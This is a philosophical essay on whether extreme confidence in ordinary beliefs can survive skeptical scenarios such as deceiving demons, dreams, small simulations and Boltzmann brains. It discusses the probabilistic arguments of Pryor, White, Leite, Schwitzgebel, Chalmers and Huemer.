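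### Why lotteries are different

Despite these warnings, we can safely assign some extremely small probabilities, such as a one in a billion chance that Bob wins a fair lottery with a billion players. We might have misunderstood how the lottery works, or someone may have fixed it, but, as Alexander points out, it is no more likely to be fixed in favour of Bob than of any other player. One in a billion was our prior, and a flaw in our reasoning gives us no reason to move away from it. He allows one exception, in which a commissioner declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, and is more probable than one in a billion, we should raise our estimate for Bob.

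*The Prediction Hierarchy* (RobinZ 2010) uses a lottery to show what goes wrong when people don't consider what follows if a calculation is wrong. A ticket costs $1, the jackpot is $1 million, and the chance of winning is one in forty million, so the ticket is worth about 2.5 cents. Someone then argues that nobody can be 99.9999975% sure of a calculation, and that a more modest person would be only 99.99% sure of losing. That leaves a 0.01% chance of winning $1 million, which is worth $100, so everyone should buy tickets. The argument assumes that we are certain to win if our calculation is wrong. If we suppose that a wrong calculation leaves a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the possibility of error adds only a hundredth of a cent to the ticket's value.

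The fourth step of the residual-error argument makes the same assumption, with a demon in place of the jackpot. Skeptical scenarios are also like lottery tickets in that there are countless detailed stories in which we are deceived, and a flaw in an anti-skeptical argument gives us no reason to favour any one of them. Each story, such as the one in which a machine in a basement in Lima produces all my experiences, may therefore have a minute probability. But S is the claim that at least one of these stories is true, which is like the claim that somebody will win the lottery. A large number of tickets doesn't make that improbable, so the comparison with lotteries can't show that P(S|not A) is small.

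### What a flaw tells us

The claim that a flaw returns us to our prior is only roughly true. Toby Ord notes in a comment on RobinZ's essay that the effect depends on how the calculation might have gone wrong. For example, if the error affects only a minor correction, we can still trust the result as an approximation.

If Descartes's argument fails, the probability we should give to a deceiver can depend heavily on which step is flawed. Suppose only the last step fails, so that God exists and is no deceiver but our inclination to believe in bodies is not a reliable guide to them. We would still have a reason to think no supreme being is deceiving us, so the probability of such a deceiver could be lower than it was before we heard the argument. If the flaw is instead that a perfect being might have good reasons to deceive people, the first two steps still establish that an all-powerful God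 exists, and deception might then be more probable than we first thought.

Learning that the argument is unsound also makes a demon somewhat more probable, even if we know nothing about where the flaw is. If the argument were sound, it would rule out the demon, so there can be a demon only if it is unsound. Suppose that, before reading the argument, we give the demon a 1% chance and think the argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. All of that 1% falls within the 50% chance that the argument is unsound. If we learn that it is unsound, the demon's probability rises to 2%.

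In general, the credence in the demon after learning that the argument fails equals the original credence divided by the original chance that the argument would fail. Someone who expects nine in ten philosophical proofs to fail would move from 1% to only about 1.1%, so the original credence is a very good approximation for them.

### Using more than one argument

Finding a second argument can reduce the chance that we are left without a sound one. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failure of one doesn't make the other more likely to fail, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With three such arguments, the chance that all fail is 0.0125%. With four, someone who thinks a demon would be 50% likely if they all failed could reach extreme credence in ordinary truths. The chance of a demon would then be about 1 in 320,000, even though no single argument is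 more than 95% reliable.

Safety engineers use the same idea. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare a two-part safety argument to a system with a backup component. We expect such a system to be more reliable than either component alone, and we might likewise expect two lines of argument to give more confidence than one.

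Ord and colleagues describe a three-layered case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. First, several physical theories imply that any black holes it produced would decay quickly. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, if black holes could be both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later layer covers some cases in which the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one part, but they think the theories behind it might all be inadequate.

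Arguments that share an assumption can fail together. Suppose two arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, including a 1% chance of a common fault that would ruin both. If they are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is about 1.2%, almost five times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding more arguments with the same weakness would bring the chance that all of them fail closer to 1%, but never below it.

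Anti-skeptical arguments are especially likely to share a weakness. An argument from God's goodness and an argument that real objects are the simplest explanation of our experience have different premises, but we judge both with the same mind. If Descartes's worry about a defective mind is correct, both arguments could be bad, and adding more would not help much.

But people can reason badly without a demon deceiving them. Someone who is tired, biased or bad at philosophy may accept four bad arguments in a row while sitting by a real fire. So even if the arguments could all fail together, we still have to multiply the chance of that failure by the chance of a skeptical scenario given that failure. If there is a 1% chance that they all fail and a 1% chance of a demon if they do, the probability of both is 1 in 10,000.

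A demon who makes bad arguments seem good is harder to deal with, because an argument's persuasiveness may then be no evidence that it is sound. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes a reader who found a book of pseudohistory obviously correct, then found the rebuttals to it obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those. The essay concludes that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, we should ignore how convincing an argument is and keep our prior. Similarly, if we would find an anti-skeptical argument equally convincing whether or not such a demon existed, being convinced by it should not change our credence in that demon.

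Such an argument would be worthless against this demon, but that would not make the demon probable. If our credence in the demon was one in a billion before we heard the argument, it should be one in a billion afterwards. A different demon might ensure that we always found the argument convincing, whereas we would have only an even chance of finding it convincing if we were not deceived. Being convinced would then be evidence for that demon and would double its probability from one in a billion to about two in a billion.

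## Whether ordinary confidence needs an argument against the demon

Most people who are sure that they have hands have never heard an argument against the demon. This casts doubt on the second step of the residual-error argument, according to which our confidence that no skeptical scenario is true rests on an anti-skeptical argument. If that confidence rests on something else, a flaw in the anti-skeptical argument may not weaken it.

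A defender of the second step can reply that it concerns what entitles people to their confidence, regardless of what they actually think. In *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, Pryor (2000) gives the example of a driver whose fuel gauge appears to read "E", which gives him good reason to believe that the tank is empty. That reason depends on his having good reason to believe that the gauge reads "E", even if he believes neither because he groundlessly suspects a hallucination. Our entitlement to be sure that we have hands might similarly depend on a good argument against the demon, even though few of us have read it.

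### Moore's hands and Pryor's dogmatism

Moore gave this proof of an external world: here is one hand, here is another, so there are external objects. He admitted that he could not prove the premises, but he thought he knew them. Pryor finds two ideas here and in Moore's other replies to skeptics. One is that "here is a hand" is more certain than any premise a skeptic could use against it, so if we have to give one up, it should be the skeptic's premise. The other is that we can know some things without being able to prove them.

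Moore's advice works better against a skeptic who denies that we know we have hands than against the residual-error argument. Someone who is 99.9% sure of having hands, and only 90% sure of each step in the residual-error argument, already trusts the ordinary belief more than the argument's steps, as Moore advises. The dispute is about whether 99.999% would be too high, and "I am entitled to be 99.999% sure" is much less obvious than "here is a hand".

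Pryor develops the second idea into a view he calls dogmatism. He argues that when it looks to you as if there is a hand in front of you, the experience gives you justification for believing that there is one. This justification is "immediate", meaning that it does not rest on justification for believing anything else, such as that your eyes are reliable or that there is no demon. Evidence that someone has drugged you, for example, can defeat it. But if you have no reason for suspicion, you do not need reasons against every possible deception.

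Dogmatism reverses the order of dependence in the second step by letting confidence that one is not a handless brain in a vat rest on confidence that one has hands. Having hands entails not being such a brain, so an experience that justifies believing one has hands also gives some justification for rejecting the vat hypothesis. Critics think this justification comes too easily, and Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, considers the view too problematic to help against skepticism.

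Even if dogmatism is true, it does not establish extreme credence. Pryor concedes that perception gives us no certain knowledge of our surroundings, and he explains that "immediate" describes the source of a justification, not its strength. People usually know immediately why they did something, yet they are sometimes wrong about their own motives. An experience of hands might therefore justify 99% confidence and no more. Dogmatism does remove one reason for stopping at 99%, the possibility that an argument against the demon is mistaken.

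### Dismissing the demon from within ordinary life

Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, rejects the demand for an argument without relying on any theory of perception. He starts from everything we ordinarily believe and asks whether any of it leads to skepticism. We ordinarily believe that there are no evil demons, so if someone suggests that one is deceiving us, Leite thinks we can answer that there aren't any and that the suggestion has nothing in its favour. He compares the skeptic's argument with one that concludes that we are not in the twenty-first century because the year is not after 1999, which is valid but has a premise nobody should accept.

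This seems to beg the question, since our beliefs about demons are among those in doubt. Leite replies that we rightly do the same thing all the time. If someone suggests that George W. Bush is a woman who has deceived everyone, we can answer that Bush is a man. The answer may not persuade someone who takes the suggestion seriously, but we can still be entitled to it.

A more careful critic might propose that if a hypothesis would make us unreliable about some subject, we should not believe anything about that subject until we have independent evidence against the hypothesis. Leite tests this rule on the hypothesis that everyone with a dark-haired parent is terrible at weighing evidence and has badly distorted senses. People with a dark-haired parent have no independent evidence against this, because they would have to use their own senses and reasoning to find it, but they can still dismiss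 it as absurd. The hypothesis closely resembles Descartes's worry that his mind might be defective, so the example suggests that a doubt can call all our evidence into question and still not deserve to be taken seriously.

Leite also denies that we would have the same evidence if a demon were deceiving us. He imagines that when he is drunk, he slurs his words but is convinced that he is speaking clearly. When he is sober, he has evidence that he is speaking clearly, even though he would also think he had it if he were drunk. The example is persuasive about what he knows when sober, but less helpful about how confident he should be. If he learned that he was drunk on a tenth of the evenings when he was convinced he was speaking clearly, his conviction alone would not entitle him to be 99.999% sure.

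Leite deliberately sets degrees of confidence aside and treats belief as all or nothing. He makes a good case that ordinary practice lets us dismiss the demon without a philosophical argument. But people dismiss a one-in-ten-thousand possibility about as readily as a one-in-ten-billion one, so we can't tell from the practice whether our confidence should be extreme.

### Reliable processes and fixed assumptions

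Externalists hold that facts a believer cannot check may help to justify a belief. According to the best-known version, reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. If human eyesight is reliable, looking at a hand justifies believing the hand is there, and nobody has to prove the reliability first. This would explain how small children can have justified beliefs about the toys in front of them.

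The second step is then false if the world is roughly as we think it is. But if a demon is deceiving us, our eyesight is not reliable, and on a simple version of reliabilism our beliefs about our hands are not justified. Externalism therefore implies that we are justified if nobody is deceiving us, but we still have to decide how confident to be that nobody is.

Another approach treats the absence of a demon as a fixed assumption. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that some assumptions have to stay in place for any inquiry to go on, as hinges do for a door to turn. When we check whether a colleague is in the office, for example, we take for granted that we are awake. Wright has proposed a related notion of entitlement, a rational warrant that does not depend on evidence. On his view, we may trust that we are not in a skeptical scenario although we have no evidence against it. Our confidence that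 there is no demon then comes before our confidence that we have hands, but it does not come from an argument.

It is unclear whether such trust can justify a specific probability. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* questions whether degrees of trust are credences and notes a dispute over whether entitlement makes trust rational as a guide to truth or only as a practical policy. We may need to trust our senses to get anything done, which is a good reason to rely on them but not evidence that they are right 99,999 times in 100,000.

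### Why experience cannot count against some scenarios

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) argues that an experience of hands cannot justify believing that we have hands unless we already have independent justification for rejecting the skeptical alternatives. His main objection to dogmatism uses Bayesian probability theory. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability and change by conditionalization, which means that our credence in a claim after learning some evidence should equal our earlier credence in the claim given that evidence.

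Let E be the claim that it looks to me as if I have a hand. Let S now stand for a skeptical scenario that includes this experience, such as that I am a handless brain in a vat and a machine is making it look to me as if I have a hand. S cannot be true unless E is, so the probability that both are true is simply P(S). By the definition of conditional probability:

P(S|E) = P(S and E) / P(E) = P(S) / P(E)

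P(E) cannot be more than 1, so P(S|E) is at least as high as P(S), which means that seeming to see a hand cannot make S less probable. The experience makes S more probable if S had some chance of being true and I was not certain to have the experience.

Suppose a patient wakes up after an accident and does not know whether she has lost her left hand. She thinks there is an even chance that she will seem to see it when she lifts the blanket, so P(E) is 0.5. She gives S a probability of 0.001. If she seems to see the hand, the probability of S rises to 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The table shows all three possibilities, assuming that she will see the hand if it is there.

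| Possibility | Before she looks | After she seems to see a hand |
|---|---|---|
| She has the hand | 49.9% | 99.8% |
| The hand is gone, and she sees that it is gone | 50% | 0% |
| S: the hand is gone, but a machine makes it look as if it is there | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The experience is excellent evidence that she has the hand, and it doubles her confidence. But all of that increase comes from ruling out the middle row. The experience does nothing to rule out S, because she was bound to have it under S too.

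The patient cannot both have the hand and be in scenario S, so her confidence that she has the hand cannot exceed 1 − P(S|E), which is 99.8%. This limit is no higher than her confidence before she looked that S was false. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, calls this the "capping effect". To end up 99.999% confident, she would need to have given S a probability of at most 1 in 200,000 before lifting the blanket.

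(This does not conflict with Leitz's point that no evidence can distinguish a skeptical scenario from the real world. S becomes more probable here because it is more specific than simply being a brain in a vat. It includes a machine that produces the appearance of a hand, when it might have produced the appearance of a stump.)

In White's example, which Moretti retells, someone draws one of three cards at random while I am asleep and follows the instruction on it. The three instructions are to replace my hands with perfect fakes, to leave them alone, and to cut them off, leaving stumps. Before I look, the probability that I do not have fake hands is 2/3. When I wake up and seem to see a hand, I can rule out only the stumps, so that probability falls to 1/2.

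In *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, Smith makes the point without numbers. He imagines seriously worrying that he is a brain in a vat, in a simulated world where he appears to have a mole on his thigh. If he rolled up his trousers and found a mole, he would hardly be relieved.

White's result is a problem for dogmatism, but it does not establish the second step of the residual-error argument. It shows that we need a low prior for S before we can be very confident of having hands, but not that this prior has to come from an argument. The prior might come from Wright's entitlement, or from a general presumption that our senses work unless we have reason to think otherwise. Pryor mentions this presumption but does not find it fully convincing.

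White's cap therefore differs from the chance that Descartes or anyone else has argued correctly. Someone whose prior for S is one in ten million could find a mistake in a proof that there is no demon and still be more than 99.999% sure of having hands, as long as the experience of hands was not very surprising.

### How far the replies to White go

Nico Silins accepts White's inequality but denies that it refutes dogmatism. He argues that whenever my experience justifies me in believing that I have a hand, I am also justified in believing that I exist, by reasoning like Descartes's. But I don't base my belief in the hand on my belief that I exist. Likewise, I might need justification for rejecting S without basing my belief in the hand on it. Moretti is not convinced, because White's inequality requires my earlier confidence that S is false to be higher than my later confidence in the hand,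 and the natural explanation is that the later confidence depends on the earlier. Even if Silins is right about what the belief is based on, the inequality still limits how confident I can be that I have a hand.

Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, question the logic behind the theorem, which they say threatens reliabilists as well as dogmatists. Intuitionistic logic, a rival to the standard "classical" logic, does not assume that either a claim or its denial must be true. The probabilities of a claim and its denial may then add up to less than 1. In an example of Smith's, S and its denial each start with a probability of 1/3, and the remaining third belongs to neither. Learning E divides that third equally between them, so both rise to 1/2. An experience can therefore support the denial of S, which it cannot do in classical probability. Jehle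 and Weatherson add that we can benefit from this without accepting intuitionistic logic, as long as we are slightly unsure that classical logic is correct.

Smith replies that anyone who avoids the objection this way has to believe some very odd things. They must suspect that there is no fact about whether they are a brain in a vat that seems to see a mole, and also think that seeming to see a mole would help to show that there is such a fact. They must even suspect that there is no fact about whether they seem to see a mole, which is about as easy to check as anything could be. Smith concludes that the objection was never essentially Bayesian. The objection is that the appearance of a mole could not plausibly justify us in denying that we are brains in vats to which a mole appears.

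Changing the logic does not help with extreme credence. Learning E still cannot lower the probability of S, and in Smith's example it raises it from 1/3 to 1/2. S and having a hand still exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The patient who starts with a credence of 0.001 in S therefore still cannot be more than 99.8% sure that she has a hand.

In his own defence of dogmatism, Moretti argues that White misdescribes the evidence. White's calculation begins with the belief "it looks to me as if this is a hand", but the dogmatist's evidence is the experience itself, which represents that this *is* a hand. The skeptical hypothesis S entails that it looks to me as if this is a hand, but is incompatible with this being a hand. The belief and the experience may therefore have opposite effects on our confidence in S.

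He illustrates this with a room that has two red walls and two white ones, where a hidden red light makes one of the white walls look red. I face a wall at random with my eyes shut, so I have a 3/4 chance of not facing the trick wall. I open my eyes and the wall looks red. Moretti suggests that this experience alone could justify my belief that the wall is red and therefore not the trick wall. But once I reflect that it *looks* red and work out the probabilities, the chance that it is red is only 2/3, and the chance that it is not the trick wall has fallen from 3/4 to 2/3. He holds that the calculation then overrides the experience.

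Moretti may have reconciled dogmatism with probability theory, but in a way that makes it of little use to people who are wondering about the demon. They are already reflecting on their experience, so as long as they can assign S a prior, the calculation will override whatever support the experience gave them.

Miller also thinks that White starts from the wrong claim, but he stays within probability theory. He proposes that an experience of a hand should directly raise our credence in "I have a hand", and that we should then adjust our other credences to fit. If the patient's experience directly makes her 99.9999% sure of her hand, the probability of S can be at most one in a million, even if it was 0.001 before. Bayesian rules do not forbid this, because they govern how one change in credence should lead to others and do not determine what the first change should be. (Miller recommends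 stopping just short of 1, so that later evidence can still reduce the credence.)

This removes the cap, but Miller accepts that what we believed beforehand can still limit the first credence, and he doesn't explain how. The patient's experience would not entitle her to 99.9999% if she knew that half the people on her ward had perfect artificial hands. Miller shows that probability theory does not rule out reaching extreme credence simply by looking, but he leaves open whether looking is enough to justify it.

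Peter Kung's reply, which Moretti describes, depends on the difference between having no reason to believe S and regarding S as improbable. We have good reason to give a particular card a 1 in 52 chance of being on top of a shuffled pack. But Kung says we should suppose we have no considerations for or against the demon hypothesis. If that means S has no prior, we have nothing to put into White's formula. Many Bayesians would insist on some prior anyway, perhaps based on how well each hypothesis explains our experience.

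Moretti works out that if S has no prior, our credence in having a hand, given that we seem to see one, is also undetermined. This may protect the ordinary belief that we have hands, since a belief can be justified without having a numerical probability. But someone who avoids the cap by refusing to give S a probability cannot also claim to be entitled to 99.999% confidence that they have hands.

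### Doubting the theory that permits certainty

Schwitzgebel raises a different problem in *1% Skepticism*. He considers whether externalism or Wittgenstein's fixed assumptions might entitle him to be 100% sure that he is awake. He doesn't try to refute either view, and he finds Wittgenstein's somewhat attractive, but he isn't confident enough that any such theory is true. He thinks that even 99.999% confidence would be unreasonably high.

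This argument resembles the residual-error argument, but it uses a theory of justification instead of the proof that there is no demon. The theory might be wrong, so it seems that we should not be more confident in ordinary truths than we should be in the theory.

Externalists have a good answer. If reliabilism is true, my eyesight justifies my belief that I have a hand because my eyesight is reliable. I don't need to have heard of reliabilism, just as people don't need the right theory of digestion for food to nourish them. Dogmatists can say much the same, since they think I need only the experience, not a belief about what experiences justify. Anyone who insists that we must be sure of the theory first is making the same assumption as in the second step, that ordinary confidence has to rest on philosophy.

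The same demand would also rule out lower credences. Schwitzgebel is about 99.9% sure that he is awake, but he does not derive this figure from a theory of justification that he is sure of. If a credence of 99.999% required such a theory, it is hard to see why 99.9% would not.

Schwitzgebel could reply that he has to settle on some credence while he is unsure which theory is right. Suppose he gives an even chance to a theory that permits him to be 99.9999% sure and to one that permits only 99.9%. Averaging the two gives him about 99.95%, well short of extreme credence. But an externalist would object that the right credence depends on how reliable Schwitzgebel actually is, not on an average of what different philosophers would allow him. The averaging rule is also a philosophical theory, which he might reasonably doubt.

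His lower figure is better supported by the specific reasons he gives for suspicion, such as some dream researchers' view that dreams can be indistinguishable from waking life. Pryor and Leite both allow that such reasons can reduce our confidence. Uncertainty about externalism is not such a reason, because it is not evidence that anyone is dreaming.

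## How probable skeptical scenarios are

In *1% Skepticism* (*Noûs*, 2017), Schwitzgebel makes the fullest case for a doubt large enough to matter. For all skeptical scenarios combined, he would accept a doubt of around 0.1% to 1%, give or take a factor of ten, which allows anything from 0.01% to 10%. Even 0.01% is ten times the most doubt that extreme credence allows. His doubt comes from dreams, simulations, the nature of the universe, and scenarios he may have overlooked.

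### Dreams

Sitting in his office, Schwitzgebel has good reasons to think he is awake. He sees his screen, hears the freeway and feels the keyboard, all at once and in detail, whereas he believes dreams are sketchy and more like daydreams than perception. He remembers walking across campus after lunch. The words on the page stay put, a pinch hurts, and the light switch works.

These reasons depend on a theory of dreams that might be wrong. Some prominent researchers, such as Antti Revonsuo and Jennifer Windt, have held that dreams can be highly realistic or even indistinguishable from waking life. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that he is wrong about the general features of dreams at 20% and, if he is, the chance that he often dreams of ordinary afternoons like the one he is experiencing at 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 4% chance that such experiences are common in his dreams. Given that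 4%, he sees no good way to justify a chance as low as 0.001% that he is dreaming now, and he settles on about 0.1%.

In a note to a 2014 draft of *1% Skepticism*, he shows how 4% might become 0.1%. He multiplies the 4% by 5%, because he is probably awake most of the times he has such experiences, even if he often has them in his sleep. He then halves the result twice, once for his doubts about how to assign credences in these cases and once "just to be skeptical about skepticism". This gives 0.05%.

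The estimate can fall a good deal and still rule out extreme credence. Someone more confident about dreams might replace 20%, 20% and 5% with 10%, 10% and 1%. After the two halvings, the chance of dreaming would be 1 in 40,000, which is still too high for extreme credence in being awake. The 5% is the weakest figure, since Schwitzgebel gives no data for it. If only one in a thousand of these experiences occurred in sleep, his other figures would give a chance of exactly 1 in 100,000, which is just low enough.

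Feeling sure that one is awake is weak evidence that one is. Toby, a commenter on Schwitzgebel's *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism* (2018), recalls often being confident in dreams that he was not dreaming, even when the events were bizarre. He wonders whether his present experience might also be less coherent than it seems.

But the possibility that I am dreaming casts doubt on only some ordinary truths. If I am asleep in bed, I am wrong to think that I am awake and sitting at a desk, but I still have hands. Schwitzgebel's 0.1% therefore limits my confidence that I am awake to 99.9% and hardly affects my confidence that I have hands.

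### Simulations large and small

Computers may one day run programs that are conscious people, or "sims", who live in a simulated world and take it for the real one. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that we should give about equal weight to three possibilities: civilizations never become able to run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, they become able to but choose not to, or they run them. In the third case, sims would vastly outnumber everyone else, and we would probably be sims. Our credence that we are sims should then be about one in three.

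Schwitzgebel lists several objections. For example, computers might be incapable of consciousness, and Bostrom might overestimate how often civilizations get far enough to run the simulations. Schwitzgebel doubts that any of them justifies a credence of zero, and asks whether 0.1% to 1% would clearly be too high.

Even if we are sims, our ordinary beliefs might not be false. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) argues that if we are in a perfect simulation of a whole universe, most of what we believe is true. Schwarz summarizes the reasoning in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, though it does not convince him. Trees exist as long as there are things that play a certain causal role and are linked in the right way to one another and to our experiences. Parts of a computer process could play that role. On this view, sims have hands and are at most mistaken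 about what hands are made of.

Schwitzgebel therefore counts only small or unstable simulations as skeptical scenarios. Such a simulation might have started a few minutes ago with everyone's memories in place, or it might contain a single city. He thinks brief worlds may be as easy to make as lasting ones, and he compares the brief ones to the sample cities that come with the computer game *SimCity*. His credence that he is in a small or unstable simulation is again about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten.

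Chalmers doubts that small simulations are so easy to make. Suppose he is in New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. Something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and a crude model would have been easy to detect. The same is true of everyone else in New York who has talked to people elsewhere, so simulating one city would soon require simulating most of the world. A simulation of one person thinking for a few minutes would avoid this problem, but it would contain only that person. Even if there were a million of these for every large simulation with billions of inhabitants, about a thousand times as many people would live in the large ones.

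One difficulty for Chalmers is that simulators could copy memories. Someone who had run one detailed world could copy a person from it, memories included, into any number of small worlds. Schwitzgebel seems to have something like this in mind when he imagines simulators who "cut and copy and splice" from a template. The need for convincing memories would then do little to limit the number of small worlds.

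Chalmers calls his view tentative. If we are in a simulation, he would give at least a 10% chance that it is small. He also argues that even his critic Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suspects that consciousness requires biological processes, should give about a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are sims. He reaches this figure by multiplying a 10% chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible by a 10% chance that anyone would make many of them. Multiplying that 1% by the 10% chance that a simulation is small gives 0.1%, the same as Schwitzgebel's figure. The match proves little because every number in this calculation is a guess, but Chalmers's replies clearly do not bring the probability of a small simulation anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

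### Boltzmann brains and evidence that undermines itself

According to mainstream physics, there is a minute chance that scattered matter will randomly form an exact copy of someone's brain, complete with false memories of a life on Earth. Philosophers and physicists call such a brain a Boltzmann brain, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. A lone brain is far more likely to form this way than a whole planet with people on it. Pittard reports in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that on some leading models of the universe, Boltzmann brains will eventually far outnumber normal ones.

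Schwitzgebel thinks cosmology is too unsettled for him to be hugely confident that he is not a Boltzmann brain. He adds that a creator might have made our world as a brief trial run, or that a "sadistic adolescent" of a god might have made a temporary Earth to watch us fight. He assigns a probability of about 0.1% to all such possibilities together.

A common objection is that this evidence undermines itself. If I am a Boltzmann brain, I have never read any physics, and my memory of the evidence for Boltzmann brains is an accident. Chalmers, following the physicist Sean Carroll, therefore calls the belief that I am a Boltzmann brain "cognitively unstable". Pittard argues similarly that I should not think I am probably a Boltzmann brain, because only my belief about what scientists have said could require me to think so, and I would have to give up that belief if I did.

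Schwitzgebel replies with a story, which he tells more fully in his 2024 book *The Weirdness of the World*. Someone lives in a windowless room and learns about the outside world only from video screens. One day the screens show the room itself, apparently from a hidden camera, and then people laughing about how they keep fooling the occupant. This footage might be fake too, but the occupant would be foolish to dismiss it as self-defeating and go back to trusting the screens.

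Schwitzgebel accepts that a credence above 50% in being a Boltzmann brain is probably unstable, but he thinks a low credence is not. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the physics would justify a credence of 0.1% if I could fully trust my memory of it. I would then have to accept a 0.1% chance that my memory of the physics is worthless. Allowing for this lowers my credence to about 0.0999%, so almost all of the doubt remains.

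The video story is less helpful in showing that cosmology should make me doubt my senses in the first place. Footage showing that some screens are unreliable proves that something is wrong, because the screens could not show this if they were all reliable. Evidence that the universe will contain many Boltzmann brains does not prove that anything is wrong, because ordinary people in such a universe could find the same evidence. To get from this evidence to doubts about myself, I need an indifference principle, on which I am equally likely to be any of the observers who have experiences just like mine.

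Schwarz rejects this principle. We know from physics that we live on a planet, which would be false if we were Boltzmann brains. We therefore have to give up either the principle or our trust in the methods that produced this physics, and he thinks we should clearly give up the principle.

Pittard defends the principle against a recent attack by Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), and draws a subtler skeptical worry from it. If science seems to support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, we should suspect that something has misled us about the evidence, even if we are sure that we are not Boltzmann brains. But this suspicion need not extend to everyday beliefs, such as the belief that we have hands. The most mundane explanation would be that the cosmologists are wrong, and Pittard mentions that some of them want to fundamentally rethink the leading model.

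### Grounded and groundless doubt

Schwitzgebel gives far less weight to the best-known skeptical scenario, in which aliens put his brain in a vat last night. He sees no good reason to give it a credence of even 0.0001%. In *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism*, he explains that we have grounds for doubt when a theory we cannot confidently reject implies that we might easily be wrong about our situation. He thinks the theory that dreams are just like waking life is probably false, but it has serious defenders, and if it is true, he might well be dreaming. He knows of no comparable theory that makes it likely that aliens have taken his brain.

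A commenter, Martin Cooke, suggests that the chance that we are brains in vats is unlikely to be below 1%. He argues that aliens with the power to deceive us this way would keep themselves hidden, so our not having noticed them is only weak evidence against them. He also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a vast universe. Schwitzgebel replies that an argument from the Fermi paradox could in principle provide grounds for such an estimate, but that this one fails in the details. Even the wilder solutions to the paradox, such as the "zoo hypothesis" that aliens observe us in secret, do not make it likely that we are brains in vats.

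Evidence can greatly change the probability of a skeptical scenario. In *Evidentialism, conservatism, skepticism*, Schwarz considers the hypothesis that someone will gradually turn you into a brain in a vat over the next ten years. He suggests that without any evidence, this hypothesis deserves a credence of something like 10⁻²⁵. If you know that someone has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to do it, your credence should be 50%.

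Schwarz also supposes that a rumour you find "not very credible" might raise the probability from 10⁻²⁵ to about 10%. This is hard to accept, because the rumour would have to be about 10²⁴ times as likely to reach you if it were true as if it were false, and false rumours are not that rare. Either the rumour should leave you almost as confident as before, or 10⁻²⁵ was much too low.

Schwitzgebel's fourth source of doubt, "wildcard skepticism", is that he may be mistaken about the grounds for doubt. He may be underestimating the evidence for alien vats, or he may not have thought of a scenario that would worry him. This part of his view comes closest to the residual-error argument, and he does not give it a separate probability.

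The table shows what would happen to three ordinary truths in some of these scenarios.

| Scenario | Schwitzgebel's credence | "I am awake" | "I have hands" | "Luxembourg exists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dream | About 0.1% | False | True | True |
| Simulation of one distant city | Part of the 0.1% for small or unstable simulations | True | True, if simulated hands are hands | False |
| Lone Boltzmann brain | Part of the 0.1% for cosmological scenarios | Doubtful | False | Doubtful |
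| Brain put in a vat last night | Less than 0.0001% | True | False | True |

Only the last two scenarios would clearly make it false that I have hands. Someone who accepted all of Schwitzgebel's estimates could therefore be more confident of having hands than of being awake. The size of the difference would depend on the wildcard scenarios and on how much of the cosmological 0.1% is for lone brains, which Schwitzgebel does not specify. The cosmological scenarios also include a sadistic god's victims on a temporary Earth, who do have hands.

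He also doesn't argue that possible mistakes in the arguments against being a brain in a vat make that scenario substantially probable. In *The Weirdness of the World*, he is willing to suppose that it is rational to be more than 99.9999% confident that one is not a brain in a vat, the scenario philosophers discuss most.

### Whether the ordinary world explains experience better

Some philosophers think we can reject the demon and the vat because the ordinary world explains our experience better. Gonnerman and Waterman, in *Navigating Skepticism*, attribute this idea to Russell, and Vogel discusses a reply to skepticism that appeals to general inductive or explanatory considerations. For example, a coin looks round, feels round and rolls. If the coin is real, its shape explains all three, whereas a demon would have to arrange each one and keep them consistent. This makes the real coin a better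 explanation, but it does not establish how probable the coin is. Similarly, a detective's best suspect may be 60% or 99.9% likely to be guilty.

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, turns the idea into an argument about probability. He considers both a hypothesis's prior probability and its likelihood, which is how probable our experiences would be if the hypothesis were true.

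1. The broad vat hypothesis is that I am a brain in a vat and scientists are giving me some experiences or other. It has a very low likelihood, because they could have given me almost anything.
2. The narrow vat hypothesis adds that they are giving me the experiences of a normal life. It has a high likelihood but a very low prior, because the broad hypothesis makes this addition improbable.
3. The hypothesis that I am a normal person in a world of lasting objects and stable laws predicts coherent experience much better than the broad vat hypothesis, and its prior is not vastly lower.
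4. So my experience makes the ordinary world much more probable than either kind of vat.

The economist Bryan Caplan asked why we couldn't compare the real world with a simulation of it that would predict the same experiences. Huemer answered that we can always make a bad theory fit the evidence by adding assumptions. But each addition lowers the theory's prior probability, which offsets the improved fit.

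Huemer supports the first step with an experiment and a calculation. He had a computer give a random colour to every point in a grid of a million points, and all 200 of the resulting images looked like static. With the 16.7 million colours he used, any particular image would turn up about once in 10 to the power of 7.2 million attempts. A machine that generated a brain's experiences at random would practically never show it a table. But this figure has the same fault as the creationist's calculation about the living cell, since it applies to only one imagined process. Scientists who built a vat would probably not choose the brain's experiences at random.

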